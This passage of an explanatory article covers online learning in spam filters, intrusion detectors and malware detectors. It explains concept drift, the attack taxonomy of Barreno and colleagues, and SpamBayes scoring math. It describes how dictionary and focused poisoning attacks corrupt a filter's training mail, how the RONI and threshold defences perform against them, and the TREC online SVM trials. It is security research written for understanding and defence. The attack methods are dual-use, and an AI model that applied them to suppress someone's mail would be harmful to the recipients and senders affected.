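# Online machine learning in spam filters, intrusion detectors and virus detectors

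## What these classifiers do and why they keep learning

Spam filters, intrusion detectors and virus detectors are programs that sort incoming items into harmful and harmless. A spam filter separates unwanted bulk email from legitimate email, which specialists call ham. An intrusion detector monitors network traffic or a computer's activity logs and raises an alarm when someone seems to be breaking in or abusing an account. A virus detector checks files for all kinds of malicious software (malware), including worms, ransomware and spyware as well as viruses.

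The older way to build such a program is to have experts write its rules. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this signature detection, in which the program compares traffic with descriptions of attacks written in advance. The alternative is anomaly detection, in which the program learns from past data what is normal and flags departures from it as suspect. Signatures promise quick detection of known attacks, but they tend to miss new ones. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give this as the reason researchers brought machine learning into intrusion detection. A program that learns its own rule from examples has some chance of recognising an attack that no expert has described.

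Mail, network traffic and software change, so a classifier has to keep learning after it is installed. Some spammers and malware authors disguise their messages and programs to get past the current classifier, and others try to corrupt what it learns next.

### The learning loop

Nearly all of these systems follow the same cycle, which starts by turning each item into a list of measurements, or features. These may record which words an email contains, how much traffic each network link carries over a period, or which system libraries a program file uses. Each item becomes a point in a feature space, and anything the features leave out cannot affect its classification.

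The classifier then computes a score. A linear classifier holds one weight per feature, adds up the weights of the features it finds in an item and compares the total with a threshold. If "prize" has a weight of 2, "transfer" a weight of 1 and "meeting" a weight of −1.5, and the threshold is 2, a message with "prize" and "transfer" scores 3 and counts as spam. An anomaly detector instead measures how far a point lies from the region that normal items occupy. Depending on the score, the mail program moves the message to the spam folder, the antivirus program quarantines the file, or an analyst receives an alarm.

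To improve, most classifiers need labels, which are verdicts on past items from some other source. Mail users supply them by pressing a "spam" button. Malware researchers usually take them from antivirus products, often through VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with more than sixty antivirus engines. These verdicts change and may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a new threat appears (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, *Machine Learning (In) Security*, 2020), so a detector that relies on them must use either late labels or provisional ones. Human analysts know more, but there are few of them, and waiting for their labels slows the learning. Many anomaly detectors use no labels and train on recent data, on the assumption that almost all of it is harmless.

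A classifier's mistakes can carry over when it is updated. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) points out that the current model usually selects or labels some of the data for the next one. Even users' corrections depend on the current model, because people notice spam in their inbox but are much less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. Legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam can therefore stay mislabeled in the training data.

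The features may need updating too. Ceschin and colleagues ran two detectors over almost 350,000 Android apps in the order in which VirusTotal had first seen them. When a test detected a change in the data, one detector updated only its classifier, while the other also rebuilt its feature extractor. The F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 65.86% for the first and 75.05% for the second. New software uses new libraries, which a vocabulary from the first year does not include.

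### Two senses of "online"

Online learning, in the strict sense, means adjusting the model after each example. In batch learning, the developer trains the model once on a fixed set of examples and uses it unchanged until the next full training run. A common practice between the two is to retrain every night, week or month on whatever data has come in.

The security literature does not distinguish sharply between online learning and periodic retraining. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an online learner as one that trains continuously rather than in a separate training phase. Huang and colleagues apply "online" to spam filtering, intrusion detection and virus detection in general, but say that the algorithm in these fields is typically "periodically retrained on new input data". Their use of "online" therefore covers both a filter that changes with each message and one that stays the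 same for a week.

The training schedule matters a good deal to an attacker. If the classifier updates after every example, a planted message takes effect at once and the defender has little time to inspect it. If the classifier is retrained weekly, the attacker must get the message into the training data before the next run, and the defender can examine the whole week's data together. Barreno and colleagues noted early on that a slow, deliberate push in one direction may be hard to detect under continuous training, because the classifier is always changing.

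### Why a fixed classifier decays

Ceschin and colleagues define concept drift as a change over time in the relation between the input data and what the classifier has to predict. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for changes in the behaviours themselves, and calls it data drift when only their frequency changes. If shops send more advertising in December, that is data drift. Concept drift occurs if banks begin to email login links, which only fraudsters did before. A login link is then a less reliable sign of fraud, and a classifier can go wrong even though the mix of features has barely changed. Most security work calls all such shifts concept drift, according to *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection.

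Much of this drift has causes unrelated to the classifier. Developers release new software, companies change their mail templates, and network traffic changes when an office moves. Retraining can catch up with such changes because they do not depend on what the classifier has learned.

Opponents change their attacks in response to the classifier. Malware authors scramble their code or "pack" it, compressing or encrypting it so that its contents stay hidden until it runs, and spammers reword their messages. Ceschin and colleagues cite a Gmail figure that 68% of the phishing emails it blocks differ from one day to the next. Once a retrained classifier catches the new version, the opponent has a reason to produce another, so the defender has to keep retraining it.

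*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a model loses when it isn't retrained. The researchers sorted samples from five malware families by date, cut them into batches of 50, and trained models to tell one family from another. The best type of model trained only on the first batch averaged 84.2% accuracy over the whole period. Retraining on every batch gave averages between 93.3% and 96.7%, depending on the learning method. The researchers also tried retraining only when a drift detector, a program that monitors the data for signs of change, signalled one. With a neural network and their preferred detector, this method reached 94.9% accuracy with about 65% less retraining.

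The direction of that result is plausible, but the gap may not be the same size in a working product. Each model had only thirty training examples of the changing family. The researchers tuned the models on the test data, which they say makes the results an upper bound, and the labels for each batch were available immediately. The models were also telling malware families apart, which is a different task from separating malware from harmless software.

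Drift detectors in this field mostly monitor the data rather than the error rate, because tracking errors requires true labels immediately. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that labels for malware usually arrive after a significant delay. Attackers can also target the drift detector itself. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on detector and classifier in combination and found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

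### The assumption of a single distribution

Behind the decay lies an assumption that most learning methods share. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, set it out as follows. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an item's features and y its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A typical learning algorithm chooses the classifier f that minimises

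Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, the sum runs over the training examples, and ρ(f) measures how complicated the classifier is. The number λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised, and this penalty keeps the classifier from memorising chance patterns in the training set.

The sum covers past examples, but the defender cares about future ones. Minimising the sum is a sensible way to reduce future errors only if past and future examples come from the same probability distribution, which is called the stationarity assumption. Ordinary drift usually violates this assumption gradually, but an opponent can violate it quickly in two ways. In evasion, the opponent changes the items that arrive after training. When the spammer in the earlier example adds the word "meeting", the score falls from 3 to 1.5 and the message passes. In poisoning, the opponent changes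 the training data so that the classifier fits data unlike those it will face. Many methods also assume that the examples are independent of one another, which is no longer true when one sender coordinates a thousand of them.

### False alarms and rare attacks

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that it classifies as harmful, such as a job offer in the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

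When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false positives swamps the real alarms. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. A million events then contain 100 attacks, of which it catches 99. They also contain 999,900 harmless events, of which it flags 9,999. Out of 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or just under 1%. In symbols, with A for attack and R for alarm:

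P(A|R) = P(A)·P(R|A) / [P(A)·P(R|A) + P(not A)·P(R|not A)]

Axelsson does the same calculation for a medical test, where the result surprises most people, and then for a small computer network. The network produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means that only about 2% of alarms are real. Raising that share to 66% requires a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, catching only 70% of intrusions still leaves about 58% of alarms real, so the result depends mostly on the false positive rate. Axelsson expects an operator who gets mostly false alarms to start ignoring them all. No experiments in computer security had tested this at the time, and the evidence came from people who run power stations, paper mills and ships.

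Spam is different because it is common. If half of all incoming mail is spam, a detector that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail is right about 99% of the messages it flags. Research collections can mislead because harmful items are common in them too. About 18% of the apps in AndroZoo, a large collection of Android software, are malicious, according to Ceschin and colleagues. With that mix, about 96% of alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be real, but that figure is a poor guide to how reliable its alarms would be where one item in 10,000 is harmful.

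### Kinds of attack

An attacker may want either kind of error. A virus author wants false negatives, while a dishonest merchant may prefer false positives if they make a competitor's filter discard customers' orders. In a 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley turned such differences into a taxonomy that sorts attacks by three properties. The group refined it in 2010 and 2011.

*Influence* describes whether the attacker affects the training data. The Berkeley papers call attacks that do so "causative" and all others "exploratory". The usual terms today are poisoning and evasion, though "exploratory" also covers attacks that only probe a classifier for information. *Security violation* describes the damage. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to cause false negatives so that harmful items pass. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to cause so many errors, chiefly false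 positives, that people can no longer use the system. *Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one item or a handful, to indiscriminate attacks, in which any success will do.

The 2010 paper illustrates the combinations with a spam filter that looks only at which words a message contains:

| Attack | Example | Targeted or indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, integrity | Before a campaign, the spammer sends innocent messages with the same words as the planned spam, so that the filter learns to pass them | One particular advertisement, or any of many variants |
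| Poisoning, availability | The attacker mixes ordinary words into spam, and the filter comes to associate those words with spam | One expected letter, or legitimate mail in general |
| Evasion, integrity | The spammer replaces telltale words with less common synonyms | One chosen message, or whichever one gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | The attacker sends spam under the victim's address, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail | One person's inbox, or those of a whole organisation |

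The paper illustrates the first row with two sentences. The planned advertisement reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the harmless decoy reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" They look the same to a filter that ignores word order. The attack in the last row is the rarest in practice. Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service, and has no influence over its training, can find easier ways than going through the learning component.

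Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential facts about its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, still classifies attackers' goals as availability, integrity and privacy, according to the summary in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator. It also covers attackers' capabilities and knowledge, and extends to generative AI.

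### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker knows

The Berkeley papers treat each attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker then chooses how to manipulate the data. The resulting errors determine what each side gains or loses. When the classifier is retrained periodically, the game repeats, and both sides can use what they learned in earlier rounds. The outcome depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do, for which Huang and colleagues describe two common models.

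In the insertion model, the attacker has complete control over a small number of examples. This suits spam because a spammer can write any message, but only a limited number will end up in a given user's training mail. The measure of such an attack is the number of messages it needs. The attacks on SpamBayes, a word-counting filter, are of this type. In the alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the examples, but each only to a limited degree. This suits a detector that measures traffic volume over successive periods, such as the backbone network detector to which the Berkeley group applied the model. An attacker can't insert an extra period, and every existing one contains other people's traffic, but the attacker can add a little to each. The measure of this kind of attack is the total amount of change.

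The setting also limits what an attacker can do. A spammer controls the text of a message but not its exact route, its arrival time or the information that mail servers add on the way. Outsiders can usually produce only items of the harmful class. If people label the training data carefully by hand, the attacker cannot choose the labels either.

Assumptions about what an attacker knows usually follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Huang and colleagues apply it separately to the algorithm, the features and the training data. Defenders should assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm; anyone can read the source code of SpamBayes, for example. The choice of features is sometimes secret, but many products use obvious ones, such as single words, and an attacker can often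 approximate the rest. The training data are the easiest of the three to protect, though seldom completely. A spammer who knows only the victim's language already knows something about the victim's mail, and may have written part of the training set. But an analysis that always assumes the attacker knows all three in full, and can therefore reconstruct the classifier exactly, will be too pessimistic about real systems.

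Attackers can also learn as they go. If a system tells the sender when it blocks a request, each refusal reveals a little about where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that an attacker who doesn't know the type of boundary could need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole feature space to map it. An attacker who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen ones.

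## SpamBayes: a word-counting spam filter and attacks on its training mail

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that judges a message by the words in it. It counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain each word, and uses these counts to determine how strongly the word suggests spam. Developers started the project in 2002, and by 2008 people had downloaded the program more than 700,000 times.

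The filter can learn online in the strict sense, because training on a message only adds one to the count of every word in it. Retraining from scratch each week on the same mail produces the same counts. The labels come from users, who tell the program which messages were spam, or from an organisation that trains one filter on everybody's mail. The SpamBayes FAQ advises people to train on recent messages, because their interests and the look of spam change.

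### Graham's word counts

SpamBayes and its relatives started from *A Plan for Spam*, an essay by the programmer Paul Graham (2002). Graham describes spending six months writing rules for typical features of spam. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives. Counting words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others worked better. On Graham's own mail, the new filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and produced no false positives. The word counts also revealed clues he had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red. Researchers had already presented two papers on Bayesian spam filtering at a conference in 1998, as Graham (2003) later acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering*.

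Graham gave each word a probability of indicating spam:

p(w) = (b/n_b) / (2g/n_g + b/n_b)

Here b and g are the number of times the word occurs in spam and in other mail, and n_b and n_g are the numbers of messages of each kind. Graham doubled g to reduce false positives and kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message, the filter took the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

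P = Πp / (Πp + Π(1 − p))

The symbol Π means that the filter multiplies the fifteen values together. A message counted as spam if P exceeded 0.9.

Graham proposed that mail programs add a second delete button for spam, so that users would label messages as they deleted them. Each user's filter would then have its own word counts, so a spammer who tuned a message to get past one filter could not be sure it would get past another.

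The SpamBayes developers began with Graham's formula and found that it gave almost every message a score close to 0 or 1. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, a significant number of those scores were at the wrong end of the scale.

### Scoring a word

Gary Robinson, who ran a software company, proposed changes to both halves of the calculation. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training mail, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score of the word is

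P_R(w) = [N_S(w)/N_S] / [N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H]

A word that occurs in 10% of spam and 2% of ham has a raw score of 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. The formula uses proportions so that a message does not score higher just because its recipient gets a lot of spam.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word that has appeared in one spam message and no ham gets a raw score of 1, although one message is very weak evidence. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, therefore pulls the score towards a prior value b:

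P_S(w) = [s·b + N(w)·P_R(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s is the strength of the prior. Robinson treats each of those messages as a toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and derives the formula from a prior belief about that bias. His suggested starting values, b = 0.5 and s = 1, have the same effect as adding one training message that contains the word and counts as half spam. The word from the single spam message now scores 0.75, and a word that is not in the training mail scores 0.5.

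SpamBayes applies this to "tokens", which it makes from the words of the text, web addresses and message headers. One token records roughly how many people a message went to.

### Scoring a message

To classify a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent significance tests. Suppose that the n scores were independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then −2 times the sum of their logarithms would follow a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If Q(z) is the probability that a number from this distribution is at least z, the filter computes

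H = Q(−2 Σ ln P_S(w))

S = Q(−2 Σ ln(1 − P_S(w)))

The logarithm of a number close to 0 is large and negative, so many low-scoring words produce a large total and a tiny H. Random scores would rarely give such a total, and the filter treats it as evidence of ham. Words that score near 1 have little effect on H, which is why the filter repeats the calculation with every score subtracted from 1. A tiny S is evidence of spam. The final score is

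I = (1 + H − S) / 2

SpamBayes gives each message a score, I, that is close to 0 for ham and close to 1 for spam. By default, it labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

A short message with ten usable words, each scoring 0.125, has an H of about 0.003 and an S of almost exactly 1. I is therefore about 0.002, and the filter labels the message ham.

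The words of a real message are neither random nor independent. Robinson accepts this and calls the assumption that they are "a kind of straw dog", made only to be rejected on the evidence. In tests on hand-sorted mail, Fisher's method matched the human sorting more consistently than methods that multiply probabilities as if words were independent. Robinson does not claim to know whether its treatment of independence is the reason.

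The middle category, "unsure", is useful when a message contains strong evidence both ways, as when someone forwards spam to a friend to discuss it. H and S are then both tiny, so I is near 0.5. But unsure messages also make extra work for the user, who has to check a separate folder if the mail program puts them in one, or read the spam among them if it leaves them in the inbox.

### Why rare words are the weak point

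Someone who sends the victim spam can change these scores, because the victim will train the filter on it. Suppose the training mail consists of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, with b = 0.5 and s = 1. The attacker sends messages that all contain a certain word, and the victim marks them as spam. The effect depends on how often the filter has seen the word before:

| Training messages with the word | Score before the attack | After 10 attack messages | After 100 attack messages |
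|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ham, no spam | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 50 ham, 5 spam | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 2,500 ham, 500 spam | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Only three messages count as evidence that the word in the first row is a sign of ham, so ten attack messages are enough to turn it into a sign of spam. For the word in the last row, even a hundred attack messages are few compared with the 3,000 messages that already contain it.

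A single rare word would help the attacker little, since it will seldom appear in the victim's mail. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which the words whose scores are easiest to change are also the least likely to appear later. An attacker overcomes this by including many rare words at once. Ordinary emails are full of uncommon surnames, place names and technical terms, so any one email will contain some of the attacker's words.

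How the filter chooses tokens makes this worse. It chooses those with scores farthest from 0.5 first, so in a long message it chooses a poisoned word at 0.97 before an untouched common word at 0.17. If all ten words in the message above rise to 0.97, the message's score goes from 0.002 to almost exactly 1.

### The dictionary attack

Boing Boing (2004) reported Ed Felten's warning that a big spammer could keep putting a chosen word in its messages until filters blocked other people's mail containing it. In the same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

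Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley worked out a systematic version in 2008, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker can write any message text but has little control over the headers, and the victim always trains on the attack messages as spam. Because the messages are spam, even a careful user would label them that way. The attacker never has to supply a false label, unlike spammers who file mass false reports through webmail accounts. The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, so the filter learns online in the broad sense.

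They put the attacker's problem as a maximisation. Let a be the attack message, x the next legitimate message, and p the attacker's estimate of how likely each word is to appear in x. The attacker chooses a to maximise the expected score of x after training:

max over a of E[I_a(x)], with x drawn from p

Two properties of the filter make it easy to choose the words for an attack message. Adding a word to the message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An extra word can therefore only help the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word, which leads to the dictionary attack. One who knows the exact text of a future message needs only the words in that message, which leads to the focused attack.

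Nelson and colleagues ran their experiments on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages built around the internal email of the energy company Enron. They drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tried three word lists. The first was the Aspell English dictionary, with 98,568 words. The second was the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, so it included slang and common misspellings. The third simulated the ideal attack by including every token that could occur.

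With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell list did less damage, while the ideal attack soon made the filter label all ham as spam. The attack messages had little effect on how the filter treated real spam. However, a user who loses a third of legitimate mail to the spam and unsure folders will probably switch the filter off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through. In further runs for the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) found that the training set's size and share of spam made little difference.

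Even at 1% of the training set, the attack is conspicuous because its messages are so long. An average clean message had fewer than 300 tokens, while an attack message had 90,000 or more. At 204 messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail together, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. A limit on the length of training messages would stop this version. The attacker could split the list into messages of normal length, but would then need more than 30,000 messages to repeat each word 101 times. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the attacker could instead learn something about the victim's vocabulary and use a shorter list.

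### The focused attack

In the focused attack, the attacker wants the victim to miss one particular message. In the paper's example, a contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees, and perhaps the standard phrases of a bid. After the customer trains the filter on this spam, the real bid looks like spam too.

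The attacker will usually guess only some of the words, but that is often enough. Suppose the attacker guesses five of the words in the ten-word message, and a hundred attack messages raise their scores to 0.97 while the other five stay at 0.125. H is then 0.39 and S is 0.02, so the message scores 0.68 and the filter now classifies it as unsure.

Nelson and colleagues used an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word in a target, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

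The second figure is probably too low. Barreno reran the experiment within weeks and reported that 100 attack messages against a 5,000-message inbox, again with half the words known, caused misclassification nearly 100% of the time. In the rerun, Barreno made sure that each attack message's headers matched the format of its text. A mismatch in the earlier runs could have kept the filter from reading some of the attack words properly, which may explain the gap. A later test by the Berkeley group also suggests that the second figure is too low. With an inbox of about 1,000 messages, 1% attack mail and half the words guessed, the filter still classified only 5.8% of target messages as ham. It marked 71% as unsure and 23% as spam, so the victim's chance of seeing a message depended largely on what the mail program did with unsure messages.

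Some important messages follow a template, so the attacker has little to guess. Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017), in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, applied the idea to Helios, an online voting system that emails voters the credentials they need to vote. They trained Bogofilter, a filter that uses the same method as SpamBayes, on the Enron mail and then on spam that mixed advertising with words from the Helios invitation. The filter then suppressed genuine invitations. A voter who does not receive one cannot vote, and Helios takes no action when someone fails to vote. The experiment ran in an isolated environment without human users, so it did not measure how many real voters would have checked their spam folders.

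All these attacks aim at false positives. *Exploiting Machine Learning* excluded the case in which the victim trains on attack messages as ham, which could let spam into the inbox. *Misleading Learners*, a later book chapter on SpamBayes, includes an attack that does let spam in. Adding innocent words to spam can also get it delivered, but that is evasion rather than an attack on the training mail.

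### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. To test a message, the defender trains one small filter with it and another without it, then compares how well the two classify a set of messages with known labels. If including the message makes the results clearly worse, the defender leaves it out of the training mail. RONI is a form of data sanitisation, the removal of suspect examples before training.

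The training sets must be small, because one message among 10,000 would hardly change the filter. In the first test, the researchers used 20 training messages and 50 test messages, and averaged over five random draws. A dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful ordinary spam reduced it by 4.4. A threshold between the two numbers caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones.

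The Berkeley group later repeated the test on a larger scale, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and three pairs of training and test sets of 100 messages each. They rejected a message if its effect on accuracy lay more than three standard deviations below the median effect of known clean messages. RONI again caught every dictionary message. The table shows what happened to legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of the training set:

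| Word list | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam | Ham labelled ham, with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 95% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 95% |
| All possible tokens | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 95% |

RONI also changes the filter when there is no attack. It wrongly rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam from the training mail. The filter trained on the remaining mail classified 95% of ham and 87% of spam correctly, compared with 97 to 98% of ham and 80% of spam without RONI. The gain on spam surprised the researchers, who suspect that training on some genuine messages does more harm than good. For many users the filter would still be worse overall, since losing a legitimate message is usually worse than reading a few extra spam messages.

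RONI does much less against the focused attack than against the dictionary attack, which damages the scores of so many words that the harm shows up in any test set. A focused message damages only the scores of words in one future message, and the test set may contain nothing like it. RONI rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In the latter case, RONI raised the share of targets classified as ham from 0 to 21%, so the attack still succeeded about four times in five.

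The group's unoptimised version of RONI made training about a hundred times slower. A filter that keeps learning needs the first examples of a new kind of spam, but RONI may reject them because they differ from earlier spam and look more like ham. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, announced the Berkeley paper on the SpamBayes mailing list and suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he thought he was already doing something similar by intuition when he picked training messages by hand. Selecting messages by hand might catch one containing a whole dictionary, but a user would have no reason to suspect a short focused message that looks like any other spam.

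### Moving the thresholds

The other defence in the 2008 paper leaves the attack messages in the training mail and adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises ham scores, but it tends to raise spam scores too. If spam still scores higher than ham, the right pair of thresholds could separate them again.

To choose the two thresholds, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the training mail and scored the other half. For each possible threshold t, they counted the misclassified messages, meaning spam scoring below t and ham scoring above it, and calculated what share were spam. This share rises from 0% to 100% as t rises. They set the lower threshold where the share reached 5% and the upper one where it reached 95%, and also tried 10% and 90%.

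In a preliminary experiment with dictionary attacks, this defence kept all ham out of the spam category and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail. The attack had raised the scores of many ham messages into the range of spam scores, and moving a threshold cannot separate messages whose scores overlap. A user would therefore have to sort nearly all the spam by hand.

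### Filters that still use the method

Three open-source filters still offer this kind of scoring. According to its documentation, SpamAssassin 4.0, the current version, has a Bayesian component that combines Graham's algorithm with parts of Robinson's and the chi-square calculation. This component is one of many rules that add points to a message's total, so poisoned word counts do less harm than in SpamBayes. Bogofilter, whose manual dates from 2019, relies on the word score alone. Rspamd, a filter for mail servers, also uses the inverse chi-square method, but its tokens are combinations of words within a window of five. An attacker would therefore have to guess which words occur together in the victim's mail, and a plain dictionary does not contain that information.

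All three can train themselves without a user's verdict, and their developers restrict this in different ways. SpamAssassin learns a message as ham only if it scores below 0.1 points, and as spam only if it scores above 12, with at least 3 points from the headers and another 3 from the body. These scores exclude the points from the Bayesian component, so that its own classifications do not determine what it learns. By default, the component trains even on messages it already classifies correctly, but an administrator can limit training to its errors.

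Bogofilter has an option to train on each message according to its own verdict, except when the verdict is unsure. According to the manual, this option requires caution because errors will accumulate until someone corrects them by hand. The FAQ describes training on error, in which the filter learns only from messages that it misclassified or marked as unsure.

Rspamd needs at least 200 training messages of each class before it classifies anything by this method. Its standard configuration file includes automatic training only as a sample that the administrator has to activate, with thresholds of 6 points for spam and −0.5 for ham. The Rspamd documentation describes a balance check that stops training on one class when it exceeds the other by more than about 11%. This check is on by default according to the documentation, but off by default in the code of version 3.14.3 (Debian's *lua_bayes_learn.lua*).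 Another check, on by default, skips training on spam to which the filter already gives a spam probability of at least 95%, and on ham to which it gives at most 5%.

These restrictions mainly protect against the filter's own mistakes and against attackers who want their messages learned as ham. A dictionary or focused attacker wants the message learned as spam, and can make it look enough like spam to pass a 12-point threshold without much difficulty. Rspamd's probability check should hinder such an attacker more. Once the filter has learned a few attack messages, it will give similar ones a high spam probability and stop training on them, so the attacker would have to keep varying the messages to keep that probability from getting too high. Nelson and colleagues thought this might be possible even against a filter that trains only on its errors, but they did not test it.

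## Online linear spam filters in the TREC trials and the good-word attack

SpamBayes uses a statistical test to combine its word scores. Many other spam filters are linear classifiers, which only add up weights. From 2005 to 2007, researchers could compare the two kinds in the spam track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of software trials organised by the US standards agency NIST.

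The organisers gave each filter the messages one at a time, in chronological order. The filter returned a verdict and a score for how likely the message was to be spam. It then received the correct label and could update itself before the next message, so this was online learning in the strict sense. The public collection for 2005, trec05p-1, contains 92,189 messages, and the Berkeley group later used them to test its attacks on SpamBayes.

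The main measure was the ranking error, written (1−ROCA)%. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) defines it as the probability that a random spam message scores lower than a random ham message. An error of 0.05% means that the filter misorders 5 out of 10,000 spam–ham pairs, regardless of its threshold.

Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes the immediate labels as simulating ideal user feedback. Real users read their mail in batches and may never report a mistake. The 2006 track therefore added a test in which labels arrived after a delay averaging 500 to 1,000 messages. On the English public collection, the ranking error of the best filter rose from 0.054% with immediate labels to 0.167% with delayed ones. Cormack's *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (2007) describes a further test that supplied labels for only some users' mail, to represent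 people who never report errors.

### The dispute over support vector machines

Researchers favoured the support vector machine (SVM), which had done very well at sorting other kinds of text, while the people who ran mail systems preferred naive Bayes, which multiplies word probabilities as if words occurred independently. A naive Bayes filter learns from a new message by updating a few counts, whereas SVM training time typically grows with the square of the number of examples. SVMs had also done worse than other methods in an earlier test on a stream of mail.

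Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs for Spam Filtering*, tried to settle the matter. A linear SVM gives a message the score ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where x holds the message's features, w holds their weights and b is a constant. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for ham. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Spam should score at least 1 and ham at most −1, and ξᵢ is the amount by which message i falls short. The first term keeps the weights small, which widens the margin (the empty band between the two classes). A high value of C makes fitting the training messages more important than a wide margin. Sculley and Wachman found that any value of 10 or more worked well, while results got sharply worse below 1. The earlier test had used a low default value, which probably explains its poor result.

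Their online SVM classifies a message, receives the label and checks whether y times the score is at least 1. If so, the weights can stay as they are. If not, the program retrains on all the mail so far, using the current weights as its starting point. With C at 100, it did better on trec05p-1 than any other single filter the researchers knew of:

| Filter | Ranking error on trec05p-1 |
|---|---|
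| Combination of 53 filters | 0.007% |
| Online SVM, four-character strings | 0.008% |
| Online SVM, whole words | 0.015% |
| Best entry in the TREC trial | 0.019% |
| Bogofilter | 0.048% |
| SpamProbe, another open-source filter | 0.059% |

The practitioners were right about the computing time, however. The version with four-character strings needed 242,160 CPU seconds (67 hours), or 2.6 seconds per message. The 2006 TREC rules allowed an average of two seconds per message.

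### Relaxing the SVM

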